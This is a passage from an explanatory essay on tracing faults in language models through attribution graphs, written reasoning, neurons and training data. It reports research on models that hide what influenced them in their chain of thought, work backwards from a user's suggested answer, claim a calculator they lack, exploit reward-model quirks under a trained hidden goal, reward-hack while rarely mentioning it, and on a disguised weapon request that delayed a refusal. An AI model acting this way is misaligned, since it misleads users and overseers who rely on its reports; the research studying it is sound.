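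Attention is a bigger gap. The method copies the original model's attention patterns, so it can show what information moved from one token to another but not why. For example, the model was asked which year the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B, and it correctly answered B. According to the graph, it did so because of a feature that marks text following the letter B. The graph doesn't show how the model picked out 1945, which is the main thing to explain. A later extension of the method, published in Anthropic's online research series, the Transformer Circuits Thread, adds the missing attention calculations. It confirmed some explanations that had been guesses, but many questions about attention remain open.

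The graphs also contain only active features, so they have the same weakness as a dynamic slice, which omits code that never ran. This limits their use for locating faults. In one of Lindsey and colleagues' examples, a user hid the name of a weapon in the initial letters of a phrase and asked how to make it. The model spelled out the word, started to answer, and refused only in its next sentence. The graph could show what produced each word but not why the features for refusing had stayed inactive.

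To answer that, the researchers compared the graph with one for an undisguised request. They noticed that features for *making* the weapon, which normally lead to a refusal, were missing when the model first wrote the word. Activating one of these features at that point could make the model refuse immediately, while activating features for the word in general never made a refusal the most likely response. So the model had the name of the weapon and the request for instructions but had failed to combine them. This diagnosis is much more specific than "the safety training failed", but the researchers needed a good guess to reach it.

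When the method works, an experienced user can usually get the overall picture from a graph in one or two hours. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (May 2025) made the method available for models whose weights are public. An outside developer who uses a model through a commercial interface still has no access to the internal activity the method needs.

### Written reasoning as a trace

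Reading a model's written reasoning, often called its chain of thought, takes minutes and requires only the text. Lindsey and colleagues used attribution graphs to check three examples of such reasoning.

In the first case, the model had to find the square root of 0.64 as part of a longer calculation. It wrote that the answer was 0.8, and the graph showed that it had worked this out from the square root of 64. In the second case, it needed the cosine of 23,423, which it could not calculate directly. It wrote that it had used a calculator, which it did not have, and the graph showed no sign of any real calculation.

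The third example is the most worrying for someone looking for a fault. The model again needed the cosine, which it would then multiply by 5, but this time the user said they had worked out a final answer of 4. The model worked backwards from that answer, dividing 4 by 5 to get a cosine of 0.8, but its written steps began with the cosine and ended with the final answer. When the researchers changed the user's suggested answer, the model's reasoning consistently ended at the new one. An engineer who read only the text would look for a fault in how the model calculates cosines and miss the influence of the user's suggestion.

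Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues at Anthropic measured how often this kind of omission happens in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured one option or an answer hidden in the question's formatting data. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had probably influenced it, so the researchers checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%.

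They also trained a model in settings where following a hint to a wrong answer earned a reward. The model learned to use the hint on more than 99% of prompts, but in five of the six settings it mentioned the hint less than 2% of the time. This case matters most to a developer because the fault is in the reward, and the written reasoning almost never points to it.

A model can easily use a hint without writing anything down, though, so these figures probably understate how informative the text is on harder tasks. In *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025), Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue that if a task is too hard for a model to do without intermediate steps, the written steps are part of the computation. In the earlier hotel search, if the searcher had written "4 May, so the date is 05/04" and then copied the date into the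 search tool, that sentence would have been part of the computation and would have shown the developer the mistake.

The scope of this argument depends on how much reasoning a model can do without writing it down, and newer models can do more. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting its reasoning into words. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. The replays of the UK AI Security Institute's incident also cast doubt on a reason that Claude Mythos 5 gave in writing for its attacks.

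Researchers are therefore looking for ways to read reasoning that a model leaves out of its output. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew et al., 2026) introduced the Jacobian lens, which lists the concepts a model is ready to put into words at a given point, including ones it never writes. It averages measurements of how small changes in a layer's activity affect what comes later. By October, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026, *Circuits Updates*) had a version that discards the noisiest measurements and reveals intermediate steps more reliably. An engineer can use the list to decide what to test next, but the list doesn't show how one concept leads to another, so it isn't a tracing explanation by itself.

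### Faults found inside models

In the clearest example of a fault from Lindsey and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Haiku was asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy and named a famous one that he did not write. When asked about a less well-known researcher, it said it could not confidently name a paper.

The graphs suggest that features for "can't answer" are active by default when a user asks a question, and that features for familiar people and known answers suppress them. Karpathy's name activated the familiarity features even though the model had no paper to associate with it, so the "can't answer" features were suppressed and the model guessed. Suppressing the familiarity features strongly enough made the model decline to answer. Activating them for the less well-known researcher made it invent an answer.

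The failure is that the model gives the wrong paper, and the error is the internal signal that the answer is known. The fault is that recognising a name is enough to produce that signal. This diagnosis is useful because it predicts that the model is most likely to invent facts about people whose names it recognises but about whom it has little information. The evidence is incomplete, since some of the changes had to be much larger than the features' normal activity, and activating the features for unfamiliar names did not make the model refuse a question about Michael Jordan.

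Lindsey and colleagues also examined a model with a planted fault. Other researchers had trained it on documents about a fictional study, which listed quirks of *reward models*, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. They then trained the model further, rewarding it for exploiting some of these quirks and penalising it for mentioning them. The model also learned to exploit quirks it had never been rewarded for exploiting, such as a supposed preference for poems that end with a verse about the poem.

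One internal feature responded almost exclusively to text about the fictional study. It was also active in all 100 test conversations, whatever their subject, but in only 1 of 100 when the same text was not formatted as a conversation. Suppressing this and related features reduced the probability of the extra verse from about 48% to 12%. In an answer about law schools, the model added advice to call the emergency services in 42% of samples and advice to vote in 56%. Suppressing the features reduced these rates to 6% and 0%.

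A third quirk shows that such a test can change an answer and leave most of the fault in place. Asked for the best ingredient in a soup, the model answered "chocolate". Suppressing the features changed this to "vegetables", but the graph showed that most of the support for "chocolate" came through other routes, which training had built separately.

The researchers knew about the hidden goal before they looked for it, so their task was easier than a real investigation. They also warn that if the method finds nothing wrong with a model, that is only weak evidence that the model is safe.

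OpenAI has used a related method to study unwanted behaviour. Its *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (December 2025) compares good and bad answers from the same model and ranks internal features by how much more they contributed to the bad ones. Comparing contributions makes sense because a feature can be very active during a bad answer without helping to cause it. The researchers then strengthen or weaken the top features to see whether the behaviour changes. Like the other methods here, this one locates a part of the network that carries the error but doesn't show how training put it there.

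Laboratories increasingly want this kind of result. In December 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced that Google DeepMind's team was moving from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks to working on problems it could solve directly. Anthropic's team has made a similar change. Lindsey lists finding the root causes of unwanted behaviour among its current research directions, partly because recent incidents have created a need for forensic investigations.

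### Going back to neurons

Researchers built the substitute network because they believed that neurons were too muddled to interpret. In 2026 several groups challenged that belief. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that a model's computation can be described with as few neurons as features from a sparse autoencoder, the most common kind of substitute. They also built a method for tracing circuits directly through neurons. By contrast, Ameisen and colleagues had found in 2025 that their features did substantially better than neurons on every measure they used.

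The boldest version of the challenge comes from *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay by Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire. The usual theory is that a network with too few neurons packs unrelated concepts into the same ones. Cammarata argues that the famous examples of this were mistakes caused by poor network designs and weak tools, and that when a neuron seems to have unrelated functions, each has usually developed from the one before. For example, one neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", came to detect "diy", and then also responded to "do it yourself".

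Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons in one open model, Qwen3-32B, have one main job if positive and negative activity are counted separately. About 7% more have two related jobs. Cammarata calls these figures preliminary and says they depend on how much weak activity one includes and on what counts as a single job.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published by Anthropic in November, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what each neuron adds to the model's output, whereas earlier work had mostly looked at what activates it. For example, one neuron in a Llama model is active for two seemingly unrelated subjects, a password-cracking program and the author of a Gospel. In both cases it adds the name "John", because the program is called John the Ripper. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

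The main advantage of neurons for fault-finding is that they belong to the original model. An engineer can trace a failure through them without needing error terms or worrying that a substitute model works differently. Interpreting a single neuron isn't enough to find a fault, though. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, so a faulty fact may not be in any one place.

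*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need at each token to keep their predictions almost unchanged. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the largest model needed a smaller share of its neurons than the smallest (21.5% compared with 37.9%), but about twenty times as many neurons. Even if a person could understand each neuron, a trace could still be too long to read, like the printouts of every activation that Sheh and Monteath considered useless for all but trivial problems.

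Some evidence suggests that neurons help in practice. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron in a retrained model with the same neuron before retraining, which helped an auditor find behaviours that the retraining had hidden in the model. They also examined models trained to forget hazardous information about cybersecurity. Most of the methods they tested seemed to have hidden the information without removing it. Judged by the models' answers, those methods would have looked like successful repairs.

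### From an output to its training data

An internal trace can show that a feature caused an answer, but not where the feature came from. To give what Sheh and Monteath call a model explanation, the engineer has to continue the trace back to the training data, as with the rubble robot, whose trace reached run 14.

Occasionally the feature itself gives a strong clue about which documents to suspect. In the model with the hidden goal, the feature that drove the unwanted behaviour responded almost exclusively to documents about the fictional study. An investigator who had never heard of the study could have learned to suspect those documents by reading the text that activated the feature. Most features respond to much more common material, so the text that activates them would not narrow the search as well.

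The direct test is to change the suspected data and train the model again. Even for the rubble robot, the result depends on what the engineer changes. Run 14 had steps of 14 and 16 centimetres, and the driver steered around both. If the engineer corrects the label, the highest climbed step is 10 centimetres and the lowest avoided step is 14, so the threshold falls from 18 to 12 and the robot goes around the 15-centimetre step. If the engineer deletes run 14 instead, the lowest avoided step is 20, so the threshold falls only to 15. The robot avoids only steps higher than the threshold, so it would still climb the 15-centimetre step and fall. An engineer who tested run 14 by deleting it, and looked only at whether the robot fell, would wrongly conclude that run 14 did not cause the fall.

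Retraining a large language model for every suspect document would cost far too much. *Influence functions* estimate the effect without retraining:

$$I(z) = -\nabla f^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z)$$

Here *f* is the output to explain, such as the log-probability of a particular answer, and *L*(*z*) is the model's loss on training example *z*. The symbol ∇ describes how each quantity changes as the model's weights change, and *H* describes how sharply the total training loss curves around the current weights. The resulting score estimates how *f* would change if *z* counted slightly more in training. A high score means that learning from *z* shifts the weights in a way that makes the answer more likely.

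For a model with billions of weights, *H* is too big to calculate exactly. Roger Grosse and colleagues at Anthropic used an approximation in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023), for models with up to 52 billion weights. The most influential passages for small models often just shared words with the output, while those for the largest models were more often related to it in meaning. For example, when a model wrote that it did not want to be shut down, the influential passages included stories about survival and about machines with humanlike emotions. The influence was usually spread over many passages, so there was often no single item to correct, as there was with run 14.

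A simpler approach is to search the training data for text that matches the model's output. OLMoTrace, which the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025, finds word-for-word matches among trillions of tokens within seconds. If a model repeats a false claim, a match may lead a developer to a page that contains it. But a match doesn't show that the page caused the output, since the model might have produced the same words without it. The search also misses pages that make the same claim in other words.

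People also have to be able to use the results. In a study by Adebayo and colleagues, seeing influential training examples did not lead participants to rate faulty image classifiers below those without faults. Tracing outputs to training data currently works best for narrow questions about open models, where an engineer already has a suspicious output and can inspect the data, correct it and retrain the model. For most commercial models, only the company that trained them has the data needed to do this.
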